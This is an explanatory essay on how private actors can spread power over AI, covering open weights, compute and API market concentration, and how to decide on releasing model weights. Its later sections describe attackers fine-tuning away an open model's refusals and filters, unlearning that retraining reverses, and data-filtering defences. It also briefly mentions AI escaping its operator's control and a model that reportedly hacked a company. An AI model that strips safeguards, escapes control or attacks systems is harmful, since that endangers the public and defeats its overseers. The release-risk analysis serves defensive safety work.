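# How private actors can spread power over AI: the routes and their obstacles

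## What it means to spread power over AI

Power over artificial intelligence (AI) is the ability to decide which AI systems exist, how they behave, who may use them and who earns money from them. A few companies hold most of it today. They own the largest data centres and the strongest models, and they run the services most people use to reach those models. Spreading that power means moving some of the decisions, or some of the money, to other people and organisations. Governments can do this by law, but private groups can do it too. A developer can publish a model for anyone to download, a hospital can run its own copy, publishers can bargain together over the use of their archives, and directors or staff can limit what a chief executive decides alone.

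People tend to use "democratising" or "decentralising" AI for any way of spreading power over it. The terms cover both a free chatbot for a billion people, which spreads access, and a cooperative that owns its own model, which spreads ownership. Distinguishing between them requires more specific terms.

### Weights, compute and the AI stack

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is essentially a very large file of numbers called weights. In training, computers feed text through the model again and again, adjusting the weights a little each time so that its predictions improve. Running the finished model to get an answer is called inference. One answer takes very little computing compared with a training run, but the total is large for a service with hundreds of millions of users. The chips used for training and inference, and the time on them, are usually called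 compute.

Whoever holds a model's weights can run the model and alter it by training it further on their own examples. Everyone else has to send requests through an API (application programming interface) to a model on somebody else's servers, and they receive its answers but not the weights.

The common labels for models depend on who gets that file. A closed model's weights stay with its developer, and customers reach it only through the developer's service or a partner's. Anyone may download and run an open-weight model. Open-source AI is a stricter term, which requires the developer to also publish the code and enough information about the training data for outsiders to study and rebuild the model, under a licence that permits free use. Companies often use the word "open" loosely. Meta, the owner of Facebook, presented itself as a champion of open-source AI, but many people argue that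 its Llama models don't meet the strict definition, as Fortune (2025) reported. BLOOM, a language model that more than 1,000 researchers built together and released in 2022, came much closer, with open code and documented training data.

AI developers began keeping their models closed fairly recently. Chatham House, a London policy institute, has traced this change. For decades AI researchers, including those at companies, shared their methods freely. Google engineers, for example, published the transformer, the design behind modern language models. OpenAI started as a non-profit with "open" in its name, but it initially withheld its GPT-2 model, citing the risk of deceptive or abusive text, and by GPT-4 it no longer published even basic documentation.

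Developers also have many options between the extremes, which Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) describe in *Democratising AI* as a range from models whose existence only a select group knows about, through API access and gated downloads, to full publication. They warn that the official level of access may not match the actual one. Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to academics and others it approved case by case, but within about a week somebody had leaked them and anyone could get a copy.

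Models are one part of the AI stack, the layers on which an AI product depends. *Zuckerberg’s AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute* (Goodman, 2026) describes four layers, from top to bottom: applications, models, cloud services, and compute, which includes chips, data centres and electricity. AI products also depend on training data. A company that controls a lower layer can limit what people do with something given away at a higher one. For example, a free model is of little use to a group that cannot get the chips to run it.

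### One clinic, four arrangements

A small clinic that wants AI to draft referral letters and summarise patient notes can subscribe to a chatbot built on a closed model, rent an open-weight model from a hosting company, or run that model on a machine in the clinic. It can also join other investors in buying a stake in the firm that trained the model. All of these may feel the same to the doctor using the AI.

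| What the clinic does | Who can cut it off? | Who can change the model? | Who is paid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribes to a closed chatbot | The developer | The developer, with or without the clinic's agreement | The developer and its cloud and chip suppliers |
| Rents an open-weight model from a host | The host, but the clinic can take the same model to another host | The clinic, on a copy of its own, if the host allows it | The host and its suppliers; the developer only if its licence or a deal provides for it |
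| Runs the open-weight model itself | Nobody from a distance, so long as the clinic keeps to the licence | The clinic | Sellers of hardware and electricity, and whoever maintains the machine |
| Co-owns the firm that trained the model | The firm's managers, unless a contract or enough votes stop them | The managers, who answer to whoever holds the votes | The firm, and through it the clinic |

Access is the use of a model, control is the say over how it behaves and who may use it, and ownership is the claim on its assets and profits. A clinic that subscribes to a chatbot has access but no control or ownership. If the developer retires the version on which the clinic built its letter templates, the clinic can only complain or leave.

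Renting an open model makes it easier to leave a provider, since other companies have the same file. But if only one company hosts the model and the clinic has no machine of its own to run it on, the clinic again depends on one supplier.

A clinic that runs a model itself controls only that version of the model. It gains no claim on the developer's profits and no say in whether the developer publishes another model. The developer may earn nothing from the clinic, so it is unclear who would pay for the next model.

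Co-ownership is an unusual case because a share gives its holder a claim on profits, but gives control only with enough votes. A clinic with a 1% stake in a firm could still collect dividends after the firm stopped serving it. If a hundred clinics owned the firm with one vote each, they would control it together, but any one of them could still be outvoted.

Seger and colleagues similarly distinguish between democratising AI's use, development, profits and governance, and they show that these goals can conflict. For example, few people besides pharmaceutical researchers would gain much from operating an AI tool for discovering drugs, while others could use it to find new toxins. If the public had a real say over the tool, it might well vote to restrict access. More people would then share control of the tool while fewer could use it, and the resulting medicines could still reach everybody.

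### The case for dispersal

Mark Zuckerberg, who founded and runs Meta, argued for wide dispersal in Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone* (August 10, 2026). The essay is about superintelligence, by which he means AI beyond human capacity. He expects people to be using it within a few years.

Zuckerberg argues that people have different values and want incompatible things, so any single system has to favour some people over others, however carefully its makers shape its goals. "There is no such thing as a singular benevolent superintelligence," he writes. He therefore looks to a balance of power for safety, rather than to perfecting one machine. Many people and businesses, each with a capable AI of their own, would check one another as rival interests do in a democracy or a market. On this view, the most dangerous thing a leading lab can do is train a powerful model and keep it for itself.

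The argument relies heavily on two thought experiments. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would have an unfair advantage in court even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is now. Likewise, if only one person had superhuman hacking skill, they could break into almost anything, but if everyone had it, people would use it to harden every system. Zuckerberg adds that a society's defenders will have more compute than criminals, and so will get more out of the same models.

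The lawyer example is persuasive partly because it assumes a courtroom, which already has a judge, rules of evidence and a way to enforce the verdict. Hacking has no judge, and the outcome depends on whether defenders fix flaws before attackers exploit them. Biological weapons fit the pattern worst, because having the same model as an attacker doesn't make anyone immune. Zuckerberg admits that history offers little guidance on this risk. He proposes tighter control of physical materials and faster approval of cures, and he would change strategy if harmful cases began to appear, though by then it may be late to respond to a pandemic.

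He also describes how his own balance could break. An AI that improves itself might learn to get a hundred times more intelligence from each gigawatt of electricity, and could then outweigh everyone else combined while using a fraction of the world's compute. His remedy is for Meta, other frontier labs and cloud companies to build much more compute and commit the significant majority of it to people's own goals. Everyone's safety then depends on how a few owners divide up their capacity. Goodman's main complaint is that the companies would therefore keep the decisions that matter most.

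Some critics of Meta also accept the core of the argument. Fight for the Future (2026), a campaign group that has attacked Meta's business model for years, sided with Zuckerberg on open source and decentralisation on the day the essay appeared. Techdirt's *Zuckerberg Is Right About Open, Decentralized AI* (2026) also supports his position, but describes him in its headline as the last person anyone should trust to deliver such AI.

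### Goertzel's reply

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has argued for widely distributed AI for decades, answered Zuckerberg the same day. Shimabukuro reports the reply in a survey of reactions that he wrote with help from the AI model Claude. Goertzel shares the stated goal but objects that a balance of power among a system's users differs from a balance of power over the system. If every personal agent runs on Meta's infrastructure under Meta's licences, people get access but Meta keeps the power. "This is home ownership in a company town," Goertzel writes. He also points out that "everyone" comes with exceptions, including export controls and privileged access for American defence and intelligence agencies.

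In terms of the clinic example, billions of people would become chatbot subscribers. *No Zuckerberg, The Future is Not Just For Individuals* (Brandtzaeg, 2026) points out that the companies would still decide which models exist, how they behave and what they cost. PPC Land, a marketing trade site, found that the word "advertising" never occurs in Zuckerberg's essay, although advertising brought in most of the money that pays for Meta's compute.

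Goertzel's point is hard to answer for hosted agents. It is weaker for models that people can download, and Zuckerberg promised some of those too. According to Axios' *Zuckerberg*, a news report on the essay, Meta was opening the weights of a model named Muse Glimmer and would open a version of its Muse Spark 1.2 in the following weeks. Glimmer is small enough to run on a personal computer, so its users can keep using it whatever Meta does, though they still depend on Meta for a successor.

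Zuckerberg does offer to share one decision, the release of models, with Meta's independent directors, who would approve the safety criteria and review each release against them. But the Meta essay also describes the company as "founder-controlled", so Meta's other shareholders are in much the same position as the clinic with its 1%.

### Dangerous abilities spread too

A developer who publishes a model's weights gives them to careful and malicious people alike, and cannot take them back. How much this adds to the harm people could already do varies with the model and is seriously disputed. A more basic worry about dispersal is whether anybody can control these systems at all. If a model can escape its operator's control, having more operators creates more chances for that to happen. Platformer, a technology newsletter, objected that Zuckerberg had redefined AI safety as a matter of who holds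 the power. Chan and Ortutay (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that his essay came out days after one of Meta's models had hacked another company.

In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI called for "pacing" AI development. In *Mark Zuckerberg's race to the bottom*, Yank-Jacobs (2026) noted that Zuckerberg had not joined them. In a post that month, Zuckerberg (2026) argued that labs already have enough reason to be careful, because people will not use agents that ignore their wishes and labs face heavy liability when their models cause harm.

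The point about unwanted agents covers an AI that fails its own user, but not one that obeys its user perfectly and hurts someone else. Liability is supposed to deal with that second case, but it requires a defendant. *Is Decentralized AI Governable?* (2026) argues that existing frameworks for governing AI all assume there is a developer, deployer or operator who can be held responsible. When the model, its training, its compute and its ownership are each dispersed, even partly, the effects compound into what the paper calls a "governance vacuum". So the further dispersal goes, the less Zuckerberg can rely on liability to keep it safe.

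### When decentralisation fails

In the Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails*, Alex Chalmers draws on political theory to criticise a group of organisations that includes the AI Now Institute. These organisations want to shift authority from companies and regulators to the communities that AI affects, and to replace corporate AI with small models on community-owned infrastructure.

Chalmers asks which community is meant and who draws its boundary. The people who come to participatory design sessions are usually activists, academics and professionals, so an organised minority can capture the result. Somebody also has to pay for the compute, set technical standards, settle disputes over data and keep richer companies from absorbing the project. He does not believe that voluntary agreement among communities can do any of this. He recalls Marx's argument against the anarchist Proudhon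 that changing who owns production does not decentralise it if the process itself has to be centralised. Small models also have a drawback, because large ones may produce public goods that small ones cannot.

Chalmers still wants power divided. He draws on Elinor Ostrom, the political economist who studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that their users had managed for generations without state control or private ownership. In the systems that lasted, the people who lived with the consequences were in charge and watched each other, several checks overlapped, and local bodies sat inside larger ones. In eastern Spain, for example, the farmers on each canal share out its water through their own association, and a court in Valencia has met every Thursday for at least five centuries to settle their disputes.

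In *The concentration of power in AI labs*, Belshaw proposes spreading power over AI through institutions that mostly exist already, an approach he calls "bounded decentralisation". In medicine, for example, a licensing body could refuse to certify practices that use tools its members judge unsafe. A malpractice insurer could charge more to clinicians who ignore professional norms, and a purchasing officer could refuse to buy a tool. The developer would have to satisfy all three, without anyone having to pass a new law.

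*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) uses Ostrom's work to distinguish open access from a commons, since both are often called "open". Anyone may graze animals without restriction on an open-access pasture, whereas a commons has defined members who can change its rules. By that test, a company's open-weight model is usually closer to open access, because anyone may download it and its users have no vote on the next model.

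One reader replied to Chalmers that Ostrom's communities wanted both to use their resource and to preserve it, whereas a profession threatened by AI may call a tool unsafe in order to protect its jobs. This worry is fair, and it is a reason to include insurers and buyers among the checks as well as professional bodies. Chalmers himself concedes the larger problem that checks on how people use AI do nothing about the few labs that produce the strongest models. He leaves the security of those models' weights, and thresholds for dangerous abilities, to a higher layer that involves states. His scheme spreads some control over the use of AI but does not change who owns it.

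### Who can act, and how

- Developers can publish weights, or give outsiders wider access to the models they keep closed.
- Customers can run open models on their own hardware, and can buy AI services on terms that let them change supplier.
- Open communities can improve shared models and try to train new ones on computers with many owners.
- Data holders, from publishers to patients, can pool their data and bargain over its use as a group.
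- Investors can pay for open models, and can use their votes to limit what a company's leaders decide alone.
- Staff can press for such limits from inside, and can refuse work or leave.

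## Measuring who controls AI, layer by layer

Each of these routes affects only some layers of the AI stack. Anyone who wants to spread power over AI should therefore find out which layer is holding them back before choosing a route, and record who controls that layer so they can check later whether this has changed.

Market shares are the obvious place to start, but several of the organisations that publish them have money at stake in the answer. The organisations also count different things, so figures that seem to conflict can both be right. In autumn 2026, for example, open-weight models handled more than 70% of the text passing through one large AI marketplace but accounted for only 4% of American companies' spending on models.

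### Chips and data centres

The research institute Epoch AI estimates that five American companies often called hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* puts Google first, with about a quarter of the compute sold since 2022. About three-quarters of Google's compute comes from chips it designed itself, while the other four companies rely mainly on Nvidia's. Chinese companies together own just over 5%, by Epoch AI's count.

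Companies rarely publish how many AI chips they own, so Epoch AI estimates the numbers from other evidence. Nvidia has disclosed that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch uses analysts' estimates to divide that money among the hyperscalers, then checks the result against what each company says it spends on equipment. It converts every chip into an equivalent number of H100s, a common Nvidia chip, by comparing top speeds, which can differ from speeds on real work. The data also miss some owners.

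A company can use a lot of compute without owning it. OpenAI and Anthropic, the developers of ChatGPT and Claude, rent nearly all the hardware they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimated that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100 chips and Anthropic 1.2 million. It put Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, at 1.6 million, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million.

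Epoch AI also estimates that the five best-supplied labs together use less than half of the world's AI compute, but nobody outside the hyperscalers knows how much of the rest is available to rent. Google's chips serve DeepMind, Google's other products and its cloud customers, and Epoch is unsure how Google divides them. A group that needs to rent chips will learn more by asking several clouds for a price and a delivery date than by looking at ownership shares.

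### Closed models and the 88% figure

People who worry about concentration often point out that three providers hold 88% of the market for AI models that businesses access through an API. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026) repeats the figure. Its author works for Reflection, a developer of open-weight models, and so has a commercial reason to stress how few companies control closed models.

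The standard way to turn such shares into one number is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and ten equal firms score 10 × 10², or 1,000. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so one firm with 40% adds 1,600 points, while four firms with 10% each add 400 together. Under US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

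If three firms share 88% of the market, the index is lowest when they split that share evenly. At 29.3% each, they contribute 3 × 29.3², or about 2,580 points. The firms that share the other 12% can add at most 144 points, and almost nothing if they are small. So if the 88% figure is accurate, the market is well over the threshold however the three firms divide their share.

The figure originally comes from an annual report by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025). In November 2025 the firm surveyed 495 people who make decisions about AI at American companies, and asked what share of their AI work ran on each model. It gave more weight to companies with larger applications and compared the results with published accounts where it could. Anthropic's share was 40%, OpenAI's 27% and Google's 21%.

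Menlo invests in Anthropic, the company it ranked first. Its survey also covers only American companies that already use AI. The report calls the 88% a share of "usage", and the World Economic Forum article repeats the word, but according to a footnote in the report, the shares approximate dollars spent. Open models are much cheaper, so they look smaller when measured by share of spending than by share of use.

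A year later, Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) separated the two measures and reported that open models had 19% of usage in September but 4% of spending. Anthropic's share of spending on APIs had risen to 55% and OpenAI's to 31%, while Google's had fallen to 9%. The three therefore held 95%, so the 88% was out of date by the time many people were quoting it. 岳 (2026), in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍！*, an article in China's National Business Daily, adds that nearly 400 American decision-makers answered the survey, and that 61% of the spending on open models went to Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot, 15% to DeepSeek, 11% to GLM, 7% to Meta's Llama and 3% to Alibaba's Qwen.

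| Market | Largest shares (%) | Index from these shares | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business spending on model APIs, 2025 | 40, 27, 21 | 2,770 | Tully and colleagues |
| The same, September 2026 | 55, 31, 9 | 4,067 | Menlo Ventures |
| Business spending on open models, 2026 | 61, 15, 11, 7, 3 | 4,125 | 岳 |
| Ownership of AI compute, end of 2025 | 25, and 46 among four others | at least 1,150 | Epoch AI |

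By this measure, spending on open models is as concentrated as spending on APIs overall, and ownership of compute is much less concentrated than either. Both results show that the index is a poor measure of control. Moonshot's 61% doesn't let it take Kimi away from companies that already hold the weights, although it does decide whether to publish the next version. Meanwhile, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle rent compute to the two companies that lead the first two rows.

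Another venture capital firm, a16z, surveyed 100 large companies and reported in January 2026 that OpenAI had about 56% of their spending on models. a16z is an investor in OpenAI, as The Decoder pointed out, so each firm found that a company it had backed was in the lead. The results may differ partly because the firms surveyed different companies and counted spending differently. The difference hardly affects the conclusion about concentration, because a 56% share alone adds more than 3,100 points to the concentration index.

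### Traffic through gateways

A gateway gives software developers one account for many companies' models and passes each request to a host that runs the chosen model. OpenRouter, a large gateway, ranks models by how many tokens (fragments of words) they read and write. In August 2026, eight of the top ten were open-weight, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, favours open-source AI.

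The shift has continued since then. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) shows open-weight models rising from 31% of tokens in the first week of December 2025 to 78% in the week of November 23, 2026. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports that they had 56% of tokens in August at Vercel, a second gateway.

Price differences explain much of the conflict with Menlo's figures. In Menlo's data, open models cost $0.13 per million tokens on average and closed ones about $0.70. If 19% of tokens are billed at the open price and 81% at the closed price, open models earn about 4% of the money, which is what Menlo found. Price has the same effect on OpenRouter, where closed models still take nearly three-quarters of spending. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had about 12% of the tokens there and roughly half of the revenue.

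Token counts also give too much weight to automated work, so a few busy coding agents can count for more than many people asking questions. An AI agent calls a model many times to finish one task and resends its earlier steps each time. In October the average request from an agent on OpenRouter carried 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for a person's request. In November agents made 21% of requests but used 79% of tokens.

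Gateways also have unusual customers, because a company that has settled on one closed model has little need of a gateway and can buy directly from the developer. OpenRouter says that it isn't the whole market. A large study of model downloads does not use OpenRouter's rankings, partly because they are skewed towards models with no API elsewhere.

Data from other businesses fall in between. *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (Blake, 2026) reports that open-weight models rose from 7.3% of business tokens in July to 30.9% in November, based on figures from Databricks, which sells data and AI software to companies. Ramp, which provides company payment cards, measured how many businesses were paying for services that host open models. In July, 6.1% of the businesses that buy AI were doing so, up from 4.5% in January (Fortune, 2026). So open models are gaining among businesses,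 but mostly in the volume they handle, and the number of paying customers is still small.

### Downloads of open models

API and gateway figures leave out people who run a model on their own machines. Downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, are the nearest measure of them. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) studied the site's complete records from June 2020 to August 2025, covering 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads. Four of the nine researchers work at Hugging Face, which gave them more precise data than the public can see.

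Raw download counts are misleading because a lot of software automatically downloads old models without really using them. The researchers therefore counted at most one download per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 total downloads. In most comparisons, they also excluded downloads of models more than a year old.

The study found that power over open models spread out and then began to concentrate again. Until late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI accounted for 40–60% of downloads. The release of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, then led thousands of volunteers to make and share their own versions. Companies' share of downloads fell from about 70% before 2022 to 37% in 2025. Concentration rose again in 2025 as DeepSeek and Qwen grew popular. Together they accounted for 14% of downloads of models created in the study's final year. China's share of those downloads was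 17.1%, ahead of the United States at 15.8%, while individuals with no listed affiliation had about twice the share of either country.

The result depends partly on who gets credit for a download. The largest source of recent models, with 16.4% of downloads, was a community page for LM Studio, a program for using AI on a personal computer. The page mostly offers other developers' models, repackaged to run on ordinary hardware. Longpre and colleagues can credit these downloads to either the page or the original developer, and they consider both choices valid. Crediting the original developer is better for a group worried about who will make the next model, while crediting the page is more useful to someone asking which models ordinary users can easily run.

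The models people download have also become less open, so fewer people can rebuild them even as more can run them. The share of downloads going to models with disclosed, obtainable training data fell from 79% in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

Download counts are still a poor measure of use, because a hospital may download a model once and serve thousands of staff with it. The records also end in August 2025, before open-weight traffic surged at the gateways.

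### What the shares leave out

*Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025) identifies four points where a large company can hold back its rivals: compute, data, models and the distribution of products. The figures so far cover only compute and models. They don't count people who open a chatbot in a browser, although OpenAI alone serves around a billion users. Download tables and API surveys also leave out people who use whichever assistant came with their phone or office software.

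The Decentralization Research Center instead looked for alternatives that already work. Its October 2026 map, by Samuel Vance-Law and Kyle Bligen, covers nearly 30 systems, institutions and standards. It draws on 36 interviews with people who build or study such alternatives, and includes three case studies by builders. Vance-Law and Bligen conclude that chip manufacturing and frontier-scale training remain concentrated, but that working alternatives exist everywhere else in the stack. They also argue that these alternatives don't need to match the frontier to be useful.

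The map helps rule out hopeless plans, since a private group probably shouldn't start by making chips. But a system can work and still have very few users. The builders also have reasons to be hopeful about their own projects, and the centre exists to study decentralisation. A group could use the map to find a system worth copying, then ask how many people rely on it and who funds it.

Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers University, doubts that alternatives higher up the stack change much while the same few owners control compute. Building open models or running them for many users still takes scarce, expensive machines, whose owners decide who gets capacity and at what price. She concludes that freedom in applications may require rules for the infrastructure underneath, like those that made telephone companies carry everyone's calls.

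Goodman's argument is strongest for the largest models and for services with many users, and applies much less to a small model on a doctor's own computer. Hosts also face more competition than the ownership figures suggest, because the number of companies running models through OpenRouter grew from 78 to 131 in a year. But some of them may rent their machines from a hyperscaler, in which case her argument applies to them too. She wants the owners to disclose how much compute they control, who gets it and on what terms. These disclosures would replace much of the guesswork in Epoch's estimates, and large customers could ask for some of the information in their contracts without waiting for a law.

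### Gahntz's four markets

Shares describe the past, but a route may take years to have an effect. Gahntz's *Who Wins AI?* (2026) sets out four ways the market could develop, depending on whether AI models become interchangeable and how much money it takes to build a competitive one. Gahntz, a senior fellow at Mozilla, writes mainly for European governments, but his scenarios also help private actors choose a route.

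| Scenario | Are models interchangeable? | Cost of building one | Private routes with most to offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | Yes | Low | Running open models, training new ones as a community |
| Brent Crude AI | Yes | High | Changing supplier, paying for open models |
| Specialized Frontiers | No | Low | Pooling data in a particular field |
| Big AI | No | High | Wider access to closed models, limits on what their leaders can decide |

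In Generic AI, many companies can make models, as with medicines whose patents have expired. In Brent Crude AI, models are interchangeable, like oil from different suppliers, but only very rich companies can produce them. Customers can then bargain by threatening to switch suppliers, but a community that wants to train its own model cannot afford to.

In Specialized Frontiers, there are many small frontiers instead of one, and whoever has the best data in a field such as medicine or engineering has the advantage. That gives hospitals or manufacturers a reason to bargain together. In Big AI, each new generation of models costs more than the last and stays clearly ahead of cheaper models. Outsiders would then find it hard to replace the leading labs and could mostly just try to influence them.

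The present market has features of both expensive scenarios. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, so the cost of entry at the frontier is high. Whether models are interchangeable is less clear. Mozilla estimates that open models trail closed ones by only about four months, and developers have moved much of their routine work to them. But companies still pay several times more for the best closed models, so they must think those models are better. A plan that works only if training becomes cheap is therefore risky for now. Being able to change supplier is useful in all four scenarios, though least in Big AI, where there are few good suppliers.

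Gahntz expects the sellers of chips and compute to do well in every scenario, which supports Goodman's view. He also finds that only the Big AI scenario would justify the frontier labs' current valuations, so their investors are in effect betting on the scenario in which outsiders have the least power.

### Three tests for a particular user

**Who can revoke use?** The list of those who can cut off a customer's access should include the model's developer, the host, the cloud company and any government with authority over them. Market share doesn't capture this risk, because a supplier's share stays the same on the day it cuts somebody off. Caudron writes in *Why Europe must step out of this AI race* that Washington cut off European access to Anthropic's latest models in June 2026. If so, a European customer could have kept to every term of its contract and still lost the service.

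**How long does replacement take?** In a mid-2025 Menlo survey, summarised by BigDATAwire, only 11% of teams had changed model provider in the previous year. The rest may have been stuck or simply satisfied. A company can test how easily it could switch by sending a copy of a week's real work to a second supplier, fixing whatever breaks and counting the days until the results are good enough. The market may look competitive from outside even when this takes six months. The difficulty of switching changes as a company builds more around one model, so the test is worth repeating every year or so.

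**Do the alternatives share a supplier?** Anthropic rents compute mainly from Google and Amazon. A business that uses Claude and keeps Google's Gemini as a backup has two suppliers of models, but a failure or dispute at Google's data centres could affect both. Google's 9% share of API spending also understates its position, since it earns money from Anthropic, which has 55%. OpenAI's compute comes mostly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, so its models may be a more independent backup for Claude. But Anthropic and OpenAI may both depend on Nvidia for some of their chips. Two open models from different developers may also need the same software to run.

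Suppose a group of clinics moves from a closed chatbot to an open-weight model that it rents from a host. Before the move, the chatbot's developer could cut the clinics off, and a trial showed that replacing the chatbot would take two months. Afterwards, the clinics keep their own copy of the weights and have tested it on a second host, which they could switch to in three days. They have gained control over the model. But if both hosts rent their machines from the cloud company that served the chatbot's developer, that company can still interrupt the service, so the clinics' position at the compute layer hasn't changed.

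## Deciding whether to release a model's weights

The clinics in that example could change hosts because a developer had published the model's weights. A developer can't take published weights back, so almost all the work of deciding comes before the upload.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) divides that work into six stages. They wrote it for Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models and so has to make such decisions itself. It covers general-purpose models at or near the frontier, and they don't want it to burden smaller releases.

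| Stage | What the developer has to do | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | List the ways release could lead to misuse or accidents | Which kinds of harm belong on the list |
| Risk thresholds | Decide what would make the risk unacceptable | How much harm society can absorb |
| Risk analysis | Test the most dangerous version others could make, and compare it with what they already have | Which attacks to simulate, and what to compare with |
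| Risk evaluation | Choose between full release, restricted release and no release | Where the lines between the three fall |
| Risk mitigation | Build in safeguards that still work after release | How much effort a safeguard has to withstand |
| Risk governance | Give named people responsibility before and after release | Who answers for a copy that somebody else has altered |

### Testing the worst version of the model

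The developer of a closed model can test roughly the same system its customers will use, including the model's refusals of harmful requests and the filters around it. With an open model, other people can remove the refusals and the filters. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that attackers may study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to retrain a copy of their model in a controlled setting before release, as an attacker might, to make it as capable as possible in a dangerous field. The developer then measures what the copy can do. Outside auditors need the weights too, because asking the model questions gives only a lower bound on its abilities.

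They describe four groups of possible attackers, from ordinary users who can only run what they download to organisations with as much money and skill as the developer. Even ordinary users can do harm, because a skilled team can strip out the safeguards once and post the result for anyone to download. The developer should therefore assume that ordinary users will eventually have whatever version the most skilled team produces.

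Releasing weights also creates a risk of accidents. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own harmless records can weaken the model's refusals without noticing. A flaw in a popular model also passes into every product built on it, and the developer's fix reaches only those who choose to install it.

The framework leaves out loss of control, meaning an AI that escapes its operator, because its contributors found no substantial evidence that open release makes this worse. That is a weak reason not to test for it, since the developer cannot switch off other people's copies.

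Setting thresholds is harder still. Tse and colleagues weigh four things but give no formula for combining them: where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it makes possible, and how well society could withstand the harm. A biology model might be tolerable in a country where DNA suppliers check every order but not in one where they don't. A developer can't publish weights in only one country, so a strict reading of this approach would limit everyone to what is tolerable in the least prepared country.

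### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds to what would have happened without it:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

The second term is never zero, because people already have textbooks, search engines, older open models and closed models whose safeguards they can sometimes bypass. If a new model offers nothing beyond these, withholding its weights doesn't make anyone safer.

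Suppose two developers are each considering a release, one of a model called Alder and the other of a model called Birch. The models and the scores below are invented. The scores measure how much a model could help somebody misuse biology, and each open model was tested after its developer had tried hard to make it dangerous.

| Model | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Best open model already published | 60 |
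| Leading closed model, as an outsider can use it | 50 |
| Leading closed model, with its safeguards off | 80 |
| Alder | 40 |
| Birch | 75 |

Anyone who wants this kind of help can download a better model, so Alder adds almost nothing for people who can run that model. But if the best open model needs a rack of expensive chips and Alder runs on a laptop, Alder could help people who had no way to run the stronger model. Its developer should compare it with the models each group of attackers can run.

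Birch scores 75, which is 15 points more than outsiders can already get. They can't get the closed model's 80, so its developer would be wrong to compare Birch with that score and conclude that releasing it adds nothing. The framework makes this mistake more likely because it scales the amount of testing by how a model compares with the closed frontier. Birch might pass as roughly level with the frontier and get standard tests, although no model this capable has ever been available to download.

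The score doesn't measure harm either, since those 15 points could be trivia or the step at which beginners used to fail. If the release raised the yearly chance of a pandemic that kills ten million people by one in 100,000, expected deaths would rise by 100 a year. No test can detect a change that small, so the developer has to rely on biologists' judgement of which steps matter. The developer should also count the benefits, such as vaccine research in laboratories that can't send their data to a closed provider.

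Birch's developer might answer that a rival will soon publish something similar anyway. This is often plausible, since Mozilla estimates that open models are only about four months behind closed ones, and it reduces the marginal risk to the harm of having the model a few months early. But every developer can make the same argument, and the small increases add up. If five developers in turn each publish a model three points better than the last, the total increase is 15 points. Tse and colleagues warn about this build-up and ask developers to review it periodically. Comparing each new model with a fixed baseline, such as the best open model of two years earlier, would make the build-up visible.

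The result puts a model in a green, yellow or red zone. Alder is green, so its developer can publish it with ordinary documentation. Developers release a yellow model only in stages or to approved users, and they don't publish a red one. Birch is yellow at best, and how close it is to red depends on whether its developer can remove the dangerous knowledge in a way that lasts.

### Safeguards that might outlast release

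Filters that check users' questions and a model's answers help prevent accidents, but anyone who has the weights can run the model without them. Training a model to refuse or to "unlearn" a subject usually hides the knowledge rather than removing it, and a little further training brings it back. The more promising methods work during the model's initial training.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to leave the dangerous knowledge out of the training data. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. For some of the models, they first removed documents that contained at least two terms from a list linked to biological threats. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training. A more refined filter used a second AI model to keep harmless documents that the list had flagged.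 The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

The filtered models did no better than chance on fill-in questions about the removed subject, and the researchers found no loss of general ability. They then trained the models on about 300 million tokens of text on that subject, for up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times longer than models with safeguards added after training. Retraining on harmless text didn't weaken that resistance, which matters to a clinic that wants to adapt a model to its own letters.

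But a filtered model can still use information in its prompt. When the researchers gave the model a passage containing the answer, it answered well. A second safeguard blocked this, but none of the defences they tested withstood retraining combined with supplied text. Their models were also weak by the standards of the time, and the test covered knowledge related to biological threats rather than the ability to carry one out.

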